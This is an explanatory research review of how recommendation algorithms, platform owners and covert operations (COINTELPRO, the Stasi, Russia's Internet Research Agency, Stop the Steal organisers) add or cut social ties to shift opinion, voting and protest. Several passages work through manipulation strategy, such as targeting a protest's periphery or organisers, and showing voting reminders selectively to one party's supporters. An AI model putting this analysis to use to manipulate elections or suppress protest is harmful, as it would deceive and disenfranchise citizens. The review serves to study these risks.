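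In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", which showed only posts from accounts they followed. Researchers recruited active American users through the survey firm YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one, so the random assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

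In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people who kept their original feed and the second is for those who switched.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% → 11.7% | 9.8% → 10.0% |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0% → 14.4% | 12.5% → 11.8% |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% → 42.5% | 43.3% → 44.3% |
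| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | 23.4% → 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% → 40.9% | 41.0% → 40.2% |

All the differences from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant except the one for activists in general, while none of the differences from switching it off were significant. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Neither experiment changed party identification or hostility towards the other party.

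The team also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The algorithm cut the share of posts by news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%, and raised the share by political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%.

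Gauthier and colleagues think new follows explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. People who switched it off had presumably followed such accounts earlier and kept following them, so the accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds. To check this, the team compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm with those of people who had stayed off it. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points, or 60%, higher in the first group's feeds. Because the chronological feed shows only accounts that the user follows, the difference must come from whom they followed.

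The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the algorithm changed opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to roughly ten people. The comparison of chronological feeds also relies on the minority who installed the extension. The team collected the lists once, at the end, so it did not observe anyone follow an account because of the algorithm and keep following it after switching the algorithm off.

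People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for news than those who hadn't. The results held after the team adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also differ in traits the team had not measured, such as a wish for control. The evidence that participants stayed on their assigned feed is mostly self-reported. About 85% said they had, and the rate was 89% among the smaller group whose setting the extension recorded.

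The experiment does not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted this result. It took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before he bought the company. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. He thinks the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative, and that the same ranking could favour other politics elsewhere.

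### Why Meta's studies found no effect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed of some Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms have little influence on politics.

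But that study only switched the algorithm off, and switching it off on X had no effect either. If years on an algorithmic feed had already influenced whom Facebook users followed, temporarily changing the order of the posts they saw would have left those ties in place.

Two other trials fit this explanation. People who deactivated Facebook in 2018 lost both the feed and the accounts they followed, and became less polarised. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

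The explanation may still be wrong for Facebook. Its ties are mostly mutual friendships, so its algorithm may be less likely to introduce people to activists, and its feed may have had little political effect in the first place. To find out, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, which the 2020 study did not do.

If the effect persists because users keep the follows they made, a platform owner could change its feed for a few weeks before an election and then change it back, and part of the effect would remain. An inspector who later examined only the current code would find no sign of the change.

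### Recommended groups

Joining a group can create stronger ties than following an account because a group connects its members to one another. In 2016, Facebook researcher Monica Lee examined large German political groups on the platform and found extremist content in more than a third of them. She reported in an internal presentation that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

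The Wall Street Journal published the finding in 2020. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was "not the same company today", according to The Next Web. It later said it had fixed the problems with its recommendations. But a later Journal report, quoted by Election Law Blog, described an internal presentation from August 2020 that showed mercenary and hyperpartisan organisations using Facebook's tools to build up groups in the United States.

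The 64% figure is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through recommendations, but it doesn't show whether that share was higher than for other groups. If 64% of joins to gardening groups also came through recommendations, Facebook would still have been helping extremist groups to grow, but by promoting groups in general rather than extremist groups in particular.

It's also unclear what "due to" means. If it means that people clicked on a suggestion, the figure may be too high or too low. Su and colleagues point out that some people who click "Follow" would have followed the account anyway, while others notice a suggestion and act on it later without clicking. Still, Facebook's own researcher concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem", and the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem in a document meant for its own staff.

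### What simulations add

Experiments last for weeks, so researchers use simulations to estimate what recommenders might do over years. In 2021, Santos, Lelkes and Levin modelled recommendations based on shared contacts. Dantas Franco and colleagues extended that model to include recommendations based on similar opinions.

In the newer model, each person in turn receives one suggestion, always accepts it, and then drops an existing tie at random. Everyone then adjusts their opinion in response to their contacts. The chance that the recommender suggests person j to person i is

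P = ρH + (1 − ρ)S

where H depends on how close their opinions are, S depends on how many contacts they share, and ρ is the weight on opinions. Each part also has a strength. At a strength of 1, a candidate with twice as many shared contacts is about twice as likely to appear, and at a strength of 2, about four times as likely.

With random suggestions, this population always ends up in agreement. Recommendations based on opinion or on shared contacts divide it once their strength passes a threshold. The threshold is lower for recommendations based on opinion, which also leave people's opinions further apart, but those based on shared contacts can break the network into more separate pieces. When recommendations depended heavily on opinion, adding a little weight on shared contacts kept the network connected and favoured moderate views. Shared contacts can lead people to somebody who disagrees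 with them, whom a recommender based on opinion would not suggest.

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, simulated 100 people, split evenly between two opinions, using a voter model that also lets people change their ties. They ran each setting 500 times. At each step, one person either copied a contact's opinion or replaced a tie with one to somebody who agreed with them. When people could choose anyone in the network, frequent replacement split it into two large camps. When they could choose only friends of friends, as a recommender might suggest, the network broke into many small groups and isolated individuals. In networks that began with tight clusters, the most common group size was about 8% of the population.

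The models exaggerate how quickly this would happen. In the model of Dantas Franco and colleagues, everyone replaces a tie at every step, but among followers of misinformation accounts on Twitter, only about half a percent of ties ended each month. The rules of the simulations by Veider and colleagues make people mostly choose new contacts who agree with them, so they predictably end up in like-minded groups. The results are more useful for comparing kinds of recommendation than for predicting how divided a real platform will become.

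Simulated people are more realistic when language models replace the equations, but their behaviour can depend on the model. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (2026), Gu, Luo and colleagues had language models play users who read posts, wrote their own and sometimes dropped one contact for another. The method reproduced the networks in three real datasets from X and Bluesky better than equations did. But in a separate test about COVID-19 vaccines, ChatGPT's simulated users split into opposing camps while Gemini's tended to agree. A company using such a simulation to check whether a new recommender was safe might therefore get different answers from different models.

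### Why an owner might choose a divided network

A platform's owner may keep opposing groups apart simply to increase engagement, without any political motive. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues have modelled a platform that chooses its users' connections to maximise engagement. Users in the model like others to respond well to what they share, and dislike being called out for spreading falsehoods. The platform gains nothing from separating people when articles are reliable. But when articles are likely to be false, someone in a mixed group will probably challenge them, which slows sharing, so the platform does best by grouping like-minded users together. This becomes more likely as society grows more polarised and content more divisive.

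The model assumes that the platform cares only about engagement, but Twitter's owners had other concerns. By 2015, Twitter's recommender suggested the most popular accounts less often than their follower counts would justify, a change that Su and colleagues think Twitter made to increase diversity.

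## Do new ties change voting and protest?

A platform owner can add millions of ties, but it is much harder to show that a new tie has ever led anyone to vote or protest. Discussions of the subject tend to confuse three claims: that ties predict who takes part, that existing ties cause people to take part, and that ties somebody adds on purpose do so too. Structural manipulation depends on the third claim, which has the least evidence. Suppose most of the people who march against closing a town's hospital have friends who march too. Ties then predict who takes part, but the marchers may have become friends because they cared about the same things. And even if friends do bring each other along, two tenants who met last month through a stranger's invitation might not.

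### Protesters know other protesters

*Social Networks and Protest Participation* (Larson, Nagler and colleagues, 2019) uses Twitter data to compare people who joined the Paris march after the January 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* with other users who tweeted during the protest using hashtags such as #JeSuisCharlie. The data recorded attendance and the network around each person, including friends of friends. The marchers had far more direct and indirect ties to one another than the other users did.

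The New York University centre behind the study summarised it as *You're More Likely to Protest if Your Friends Are Protesting, Too*. That is reasonable as a prediction, but it doesn't establish that friends influenced each other, because nobody assigned the friendships at random. Two people who followed each other because they both cared about press freedom might have marched even without hearing from each other.

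### How friends affect turnout

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment that could distinguish friends' influence on each other from their similarity (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million adult users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feeds, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

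Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw Facebook's voting reminder with their friends' faces than among people who saw nothing. It was no higher among people who saw the reminder without faces, so the gain seems to have come from seeing that friends had voted. Facebook had made some existing ties more visible but had not added any.

To find out whether the effect spread, Bond and colleagues compared the friends of people who had seen the reminder with the friends of people who had not. They found an effect on voting only among close friends, the pairs who interacted most on the site. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who saw the reminder raised a person's own chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. The other 139 had no detectable effect on voting, although they made people slightly more likely to click "I Voted". Weak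 ties may therefore change how many people appear to vote without changing turnout.

The team estimated that the reminder produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends, together roughly 0.4% of the votes cast. The estimate for close friends depends on an effect that was only just statistically significant. The researchers observed an effect of 0.224 points, and when they shuffled at random who had received the reminder, 95% of the results fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points.

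In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to see the messages and 73.91% among the 150,000 assigned to see none, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimated effect to 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend who received the reminder raised a person's likelihood of voting by 0.10 points, less than half the 2010 figure.

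The national totals are extrapolated from records for 14.5 million people who were assigned the messages, in states with about 40% of registered voters. The direct effect is 0.0024 × 14.5 million / 0.4, or about 90,000 votes. With five close friends each, the indirect effect is 0.001 × 5 × 14.5 million / 0.4, or about 180,000 votes.

Both trials changed who received a message but didn't change who was friends with whom. They are good evidence that friends cause each other to vote, but they don't show what happens when someone gains a friend. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) reruns the 2010 trial with language models as the voters, but it also keeps the network fixed and varies only the message.

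Closer relationships seem to have larger effects. Before a 2012 election for police commissioner in Birmingham, England, Foos and de Rooij arranged phone calls to people in two-voter households. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyses the results. The call raised turnout by about 7 percentage points among people who took it and whose housemate did not, and by about 10 points among people who had no call but whose housemate took one. The call probably did not affect the housemate more than the person who answered, so it is safer to conclude that the two effects were similar.

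Text messages from friends also work well. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, people used an app called Outvote to text voting reminders to their phone contacts. Users queued the contacts they wanted to text, and the app skipped each one with a probability of 5%. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) used these skips as an experiment, although many users gave up before the end of their queues and some went back and texted people the app had skipped.

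The team focused on the 27,464 contacts for whom it had the most reliable records:

| | Not skipped | Skipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a text | 42.7% | 17.3% | 25.4 points |
| Voted | 78.9% | 75.9% | 3.0 points |

If skipping affected turnout only by stopping texts, the 3.0 points must come from the 25.4% of people for whom skipping determined whether they got a text. The effect of a text on their turnout would then be 3.0 / 0.254, or about 12 points. Adjusting for age, past voting and other traits reduced this to 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3).

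Texts from organisations raise turnout much less. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* reports a gain of 0.25 points in the same elections. The wording probably doesn't explain the difference, since 98% of the friends' messages used a standard text or a near copy. But the skipped group had only 1,454 people, so the true effect of a friend's text could be far smaller than 8.3 points.

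### What a new social network did in Russia

Protest is harder to study than voting because nobody keeps a register of who attends. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, therefore compared Russian cities to find out whether VK, the country's largest social network, had helped to cause the protests of December 2011. Evidence of fraud in parliamentary elections had set off protests in 133 of the 625 cities studied.

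Cities with many VK users could differ from others in many ways, so the team looked for a chance event that had given some cities more users. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited fellow students to join. They brought in friends and relatives from home. If two similar cities had each sent 40 students to the university over the years, but 30 from the first and 10 from the second had overlapped with Durov, the first would have had a head start on VK for reasons unrelated to its politics. Cities that had sent more of Durov's contemporaries did have more VK members in 2011, while the numbers of older and younger students they had sent did not predict membership.

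On this evidence, a 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. These figures are best treated as approximate, because a 2023 *Online Corrigendum* corrected an error in two of the control variables. VK membership in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, before VK existed.

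VK seems to have increased protest by making it easier to coordinate, rather than by turning people against the government. Where it had more users, the ruling side won a larger share of the vote, and people surveyed weeks before the election were less likely to say they were ready to protest. The effect on protest was also larger in bigger cities, which the researchers' model predicts if VK made it easier to coordinate, but not if it merely spread bad news about the government.

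The VK study is the best evidence that giving people new connections can lead them to protest. But VK gave whole cities a new way to communicate, and many of its early ties were between people who already knew each other. Nobody was choosing ties for a political purpose, and the study can't isolate the effect of any single tie.

### Students who marched together

In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) gave randomly chosen university students in Hong Kong an indirect incentive to attend one antiauthoritarian march, then recorded whether the students went to later ones. They also varied how many students received the incentive in each group with the same subject and year of study.

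The incentive raised later attendance only when enough of a student's social network had received it too. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that the way to build a lasting movement is "through social groups".

The students already knew each other, so this is also evidence about existing ties. But it supports threshold models' prediction that scattered recruits achieve little, so an operator would do better to recruit most members of a few friend groups. This is hard for an outsider, because close friends are likely to tell each other about a stranger who has approached all of them.

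### Ties that researchers added

The closest test of deliberately added ties took place during the 2024 US election. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some participants could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos, and they watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group.

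Participants who followed creators with some political content held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those who followed creators with none. Those who followed mainly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. But the study found no effect on voter registration, turnout, attendance at protests or other political activity.

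The result separates persuading people from mobilising them. Turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, which left fewer people to mobilise. The new ties were also to strangers who didn't know their new followers existed, so no one would be disappointed if a follower didn't vote. Persuasion may be enough for a manipulator, because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes and a new voter changes it by one.

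It was also expensive. At up to $180 per person, reaching 100,000 people would cost as much as $18 million. Simply recommending the creators increased viewing only modestly. Someone who adds a tie also doesn't control what else the feed will show. The participants who followed non-political creators became more conservative, probably because they spent more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well.

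Creators had advantages that most false accounts lack, including practised videos and a public persona that followers could come to trust. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 4,423 registered voters were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week on a platform. The experiment tested messages and did not connect participants with new allies, but the small effect is a reason to doubt that regular contact alone gives an artificial acquaintance the influence of a friend.

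### The edge of a protest

A manipulator also has to decide which people are worth reaching. Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, examined 30 million tweets about the 2013 protests in Istanbul's Gezi Park. They built a network of who had retweeted whom, then removed the least connected people in stages. The first stage removed everyone with only one tie, including people left with one tie after others were removed. The next did the same for people with two ties, and so on until only a densely connected core remained.

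The outermost layer held 38% of the network's accounts, the next layer 15%, and the innermost 0.13%. People at the edge each posted little, but removing the five outermost layers cut the protest's reach (the combined follower counts of everyone involved) by slightly more than half. In data on the Occupy and Indignados movements, removing three layers had about the same effect.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI swarms could work at the edges of networks, "where early mobilization often begins". The Gezi data support the idea that the edge matters for publicity, but they don't show that protest starts there. The users whose tweets placed them in the park were mostly at the core, and information flowed mainly outwards from them.

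An operator who wanted to hide a protest would therefore target its casual supporters, and one who wanted to stop it would target its organisers. The two outermost layers of the Gezi network alone contained more than a million accounts, so an outside operator could hardly approach casual supporters one by one. A platform owner could reduce these supporters' effect by showing their retweets to fewer people. The organisers are few enough for an outsider to reach, but they are the most committed and have the most ties to one another.

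### Keeping people at home

Governments have tried to stop people from gathering by controlling what they see from each other online. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts about events that could bring people out together, even when the posts supported the government. This indicates that the censors feared gatherings, but it doesn't show whether deleting the posts prevented any protests.

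Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) found that Chinese social media greatly raised the probability of protest waves in many cities at once, even though it carried hardly any content that explicitly helped people to organise. So censoring calls to action may not be enough to stop protests from spreading while people can still see what others are doing elsewhere. A government with that aim would have more reason to cut the connections between people in different cities.

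The nearest evidence on whether separation works comes from the Russian study. Some cities' users were split between VK and Facebook, which made it harder for them to reach one another. Enikolopov and colleagues measured the split as the probability that two randomly chosen users belonged to different networks. If 90% use one network and 10% the other, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, while an even split gives 50%. For a given total number of users, cities with a higher probability had fewer protests, although the result was statistically significant only in larger cities. People discussed the electoral fraud widely on both networks, so a lack of news is an unlikely explanation.

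But users chose which network to join, and cities where many people preferred Facebook may have differed in other ways. No experiment seems to have cut ties between people and then measured turnout or protest. Close friendships matter most for turnout, and they would be the hardest to cut online because close friends usually see each other in person.

### How much would it take to change a result?

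The trials' results vary widely depending on who does the prompting. The last column of the table assumes that each prompt reaches 100,000 people.

| What happened | Effect on a person's turnout | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| Their housemate took a campaign call (UK, 2012) | About 10 points | 10,000 |
| A friend texted them (US, 2018) | 8.3 points | 8,300 |
| An organisation texted them (US, 2018) | 0.25 points | 250 |
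| A close Facebook friend saw a reminder (US, 2010) | 0.22 points | 220 |
| A close Facebook friend saw a reminder (US, 2012) | 0.10 points | 100 |
| Another Facebook friend saw a reminder (US, 2010) | None detected | – |
| They followed five creators for pay (US, 2024) | None detected | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the first two cover only people whom a call or text reached, while the Facebook rows include friends who had already voted or who ignored the reminder. Still, the largest effects all come from relationships that existed long before the campaign.

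An outside operator could need thousands of false accounts to form 100,000 ties. Even if each new tie affected voting as much as a close friend who had seen Facebook's reminder, the operator would gain only 100 to 220 votes, fewer than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. Closing a 20-vote margin in a council race would take 9,000 to 20,000 such ties, and many council districts have fewer voters than that. A lasting friendship may affect voting more than the reminder did, but the ties a stranger can add are more like the ordinary Facebook friendships that had no detectable effect.

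The case for worrying about platform owners is stronger. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) argues that the 2010 reminder may have decided some races even though Facebook showed it to almost everyone. Its example is Vermont, where it assumes that extra votes from Facebook users would have favoured the Democrats. Vermont has about 0.2% of the US population, so its share of the 340,000 extra votes would be around 700, and some of those would have gone to Republicans. The extra votes could therefore have changed the result only in a race with a margin of a few hundred votes or less.

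An owner who wanted to help one side could do far more by choosing who saw the pictures of friends. Suppose the owner showed them to a million likely supporters of one party in a single state and gave everyone else the plain reminder. At the rates in the two Facebook trials, the direct effect would be 2,400 to 3,900 extra votes, and the effect through close friends could raise the total to between 7,000 and 22,000. That is many times the winning margin in Florida in 2000. Everyone would get a reminder to vote, and few people would have any reason to compare theirs with a neighbour's.

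Small changes might also be enough to affect a protest. VK affected protests only in cities where its membership was above a critical level, so a few hundred extra ties might matter a great deal in a city close to that level, even if they made no difference in most others. But the researchers found the level by comparing hundreds of cities after the protests, and a manipulator would have to guess beforehand which city was close to it.

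## Who has tried to reshape political networks?

The FBI and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, were trying to break up political networks decades before social media existed. Both tried to turn people who knew each other into strangers or enemies, and both left files that people outside the agencies later read. Evidence about recent operations comes mostly from social media companies, whose records cover accounts, posts and clicks. Outsiders have often joined political groups or built their own, but there are few documented cases of anyone deliberately connecting or separating real people. Almost nobody has measured the political effect of these operations.

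### The FBI's letters

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran covert programmes, together called COINTELPRO, against communists, the Ku Klux Klan, Black political organisations and the student left. The US Senate Select Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report that drew on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, put the number of approved actions at 2,370. About 28% aimed to set members of a group against each other or keep apart groups that might have become allies.

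The alliance between the Black Panther Party and Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a left-wing student organisation, particularly worried the Bureau. Posing as an angry Panther supporter, agents sent leaders of the Panthers and the student left a letter calling for a complete break with SDS. They also sent a Panther in New Jersey a page of insults supposedly from an SDS member. An alliance between two organisations often depends on a few people who trust each other, so a forged quarrel between leaders can do more damage than one between ordinary members.

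Another technique was to spread a false rumour that somebody was an informer. The FBI used a real informer to do this to a San Diego man who advised people on avoiding the military draft. The informer remarked at a meeting that two men had been arrested soon after the adviser learned where they were. The field office reported that everyone in the group and in related groups nearby had ostracised the adviser. Mutual friends can usually repair a broken friendship, but they had heard the rumour too, so he lost all his ties in the group at once.

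The Bureau also moved people from one group to another. Its informers founded a Klan organisation to draw members away from the United Klans of America. The new organisation had 250 members at its height, some of them real Klansmen who did not know that the FBI had set it up.

It is hard to tell how well any of this worked. Field offices reported results for only 527 actions, or 22%, even though they were told to assume, when in doubt, that the FBI had caused whatever they observed. Agents who reported good results often received a commendation or a bonus. The reported results include at least four assaults. George Moore, who ran the section responsible for Black organisations, said that as far as he knew nobody had died because of a false rumour that they were an informer. When investigators asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

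It is also unclear how much staff time the programme took, because its agents and informers did ordinary investigative work too, and Bureau witnesses admitted that the two kinds of work were not clearly separated. The programme was small for a national police force, with about three approved actions a week. But headquarters had to approve each one, and field offices usually had to report on results every 90 days.

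### The Stasi's quiet methods

The Stasi adopted similar methods as policy in 1976. East Germany had just won international recognition and promised to respect human rights, so arresting critics had become embarrassing. Directive 1/76 told officers to use *Zersetzung*, roughly "decomposition", to splinter, paralyse, disorganise and isolate opponents. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, officers tried to create mistrust, envy and rivalry inside groups. A plan against a group needed approval from the minister or a deputy.

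LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), an account by the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the East German dictatorship, describes several cases. In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several members of a dissident circle in Jena but deliberately did not arrest another member, Siegfried Reiprich. Interrogators then told or hinted to the prisoners that he had testified against them. When the Stasi later deported the prisoners to West Germany, some of them publicly discussed their suspicions of him. The rumour did not fully disappear until the Stasi's files were opened after the state collapsed.

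In 1983 the Stasi targeted a peace group in the Berlin district of Pankow. It circulated faked photographs to suggest that the group's pastor was having an affair. When she went to the police, the Stasi had them question her friends, relatives and even strangers, which spread the rumour further. Large numbers of Stasi staff also attended the group's public meetings and stifled discussion. The aim was to keep the group from forming new ties by making the meetings so dull that newcomers looking for open debate would not come back.

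One plan that failed targeted the dissident Wolfgang Templin. For weeks, strangers arrived at his home because somebody had answered their small advertisements in his name. They were furious at first, but he kept the forged cards and showed them to later visitors, who calmed down more quickly. Unlike Reiprich, who could only deny a rumour, Templin had physical evidence. The Stasi gave up after he made the story public and the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported it.

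In a June 1989 report, the Stasi (1989) counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 people, about 60 of whom it considered the hard core. It admitted that efforts to reduce the number of groups had failed, because as many new ones had formed as it had dissolved. More than half dated from before 1985. Nearly all of them met within the Protestant churches, which gave them rooms, equipment and a steady supply of sympathetic people, so a group that was broken up could easily form again.

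The branch of the Stasi responsible for opposition had almost 1,500 full-time staff in 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. That was about three staff for every five people in the opposition groups, although the same staff also watched the churches, the arts and parts of the state. The Stasi as a whole had about 189,000 informers, one for every 89 East Germans.

*Zersetzung* may still have limited the opposition, since without it there might have been far more than 160 groups. It certainly harmed individuals, and in 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 people had suffered lasting damage. But although the East German state had unusual power over its citizens and broke up many friendships, it could not stop the opposition from regrouping.

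### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that its campaign tried to divide Americans by race, ideology and social outlook, provoked real-world events, and supported Russia's preferred candidate in 2016. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* found that the company's Twitter accounts used racial and political identities to infiltrate distinct groups of real users across the political spectrum.

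According to a US federal indictment of February 2018, more than 80 of the agency's employees were working on its American project by July 2016. By September the monthly budget of the wider operation, which also covered other countries, exceeded 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million. The employees ran Facebook pages with names such as Secured Borders, Blacktivist and Heart of Texas, and many of the agency's pages grew to hundreds of thousands of followers. The indictment's claims never went to trial, but the Senate committee reached similar conclusions.

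The agency also brought people together in person. In May 2016 it used two of its pages, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America, to call opposing rallies at the same Islamic centre in Houston, and people came to both. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate committee, said that promoting them had cost about $200. Facebook told the committee that the agency had created 129 events, that about 338,000 accounts had seen them, and that 62,500 had said they would attend, but nobody knows how many did.

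The agency recruited Americans for jobs that its staff could not do from St Petersburg. These recruits did not know whom they were working for. According to the indictment, the agency paid one person to build a cage on a truck and another to play Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform at rallies in Florida.

People who follow a Facebook page have a tie to the page, not to each other, so most of the ties the agency created disappeared when Facebook removed its pages. People who met at a rally might have stayed in touch, but nobody seems to have followed up with the participants to find out.

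The best study of the agency's effect, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that seeing the agency's posts had changed users' attitudes or votes in 2016. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, according to a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats and independents, so the posts mostly reached people likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

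This is good evidence against the idea that the tweets swung the election. But the study measured only posts that people could have seen on Twitter. It did not count who joined a group, went to a rally or made a friend there. Activists are also too rare for a general survey to detect much change among them. A campaign that led a few hundred people to protest could leave the average voter's opinion unchanged.

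### Who filled the Stop the Steal groups

After the November 2020 presidential election, Trump supporters who claimed it had been stolen gathered in Facebook groups under the slogan "Stop the Steal". Facebook shut down the first group, which appeared on election night, but others quickly replaced it. The company later studied how the groups had grown, and BuzzFeed News published the internal report in 2021. The whistleblower Frances Haugen also disclosed the report to US regulators and Congress (NPR, 2021).

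| Facebook's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 67% | Share of all joins to the groups that came through invitations |
| 30% | Share of all invitations sent by the most active 0.3% of inviters |
| 82% | Share of inviters who invited fewer than 10 people |
| 137 | People in the top group who had each invited more than 500 others |
| 88 | How many of those 137 also ran other Stop the Steal groups |

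If every invitation was equally likely to succeed, the most active 0.3% brought in about a fifth of all members (30% of 67%), not two thirds. Their invitations may have worked less well than average, since most of the 137 people had more than half of their own friend requests rejected. Even so, the 137 sent at least 68,500 invitations in a single group.

Facebook had already capped invitations at 100 per person per day because "super-inviters" had helped anti-quarantine groups grow earlier in the pandemic. A determined person could still invite 500 people in five days. Facebook added a tighter hourly limit for some new groups but concluded that these limits had worked only partly.

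The company was slow to see what was happening because it judged each group, page and post separately. Most posts broke no rules, and Facebook acted against a group only when its violations passed a threshold. Soon after election night, investigators looked for signs of coordination across the new groups, but the early evidence was unclear, and staff could not tell whether they were watching an organised campaign or frightened voters exercising free speech. The company saw only later how closely the groups were connected, through shared administrators and inviters who regularly interacted with one another. Facebook's rules were also designed to catch fake accounts, but most of the administrators were real people acting under their own names. The report says the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

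This is the clearest record of a few people adding political ties on a large scale, but it is only partly a case of structural manipulation. The organisers were open about their cause, and some led public rallies. But 125 of the 137 super-inviters had probably disguised where they lived, and the invitations did not reveal that the same people were filling several groups. About a third of the members joined without an invitation. The report says the movement helped incite the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but does not estimate how many people went because of a group they had been invited to.

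Facebook then used its own power over ties to slow the growth of Patriot Party, a rival movement with similar claims. When it removed a group, it limited the features of other groups that many of the former members joined. Of the members of Stop the Steal groups that Facebook had acted against, only 1.1% joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against. Facebook credited its own measures for the movement's failure to spread, but perhaps few people wanted to switch. A company that can do this to a violent movement could also do it to a peaceful one, such as the campaign to save the town's hospital.

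### Campaigns that use friendships openly

Parties also use people's networks lawfully. In 2012 Barack Obama's campaign had no phone number for half of the young voters it was targeting in swing states. More than a million supporters signed up for its Facebook application and let the campaign see their lists of friends, which included about 85% of the voters it had no number for. The application then suggested which friends each supporter should contact. Over 600,000 supporters made more than five million contacts this way, according to Time's *Friended* (2012).

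In its own early tests, the campaign found that people who heard from a friend were more likely to register and to vote early than similar people who did not. Rayid Ghani, one of the campaign's data scientists, writes in *What can non-profits learn from social media targeting* that about half of the users who saw suggested friends shared something, with 10 to 15 friends on average, and that 15% of those friends clicked on it.

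The Obama campaign did not add or cut any ties, or pretend to be anybody's friend. Supporters knew who was asking, and they chose whether to send each message. But their friends had not agreed to let the campaign look at their data, and could not tell that a computer had picked them. The Benton Institute's *Obama Campaign’s “Targeted Share” App Also Used Facebook Data* quotes Carol Davidsen, a campaign official, as saying the campaign had been able to download "the entire social network of the US".

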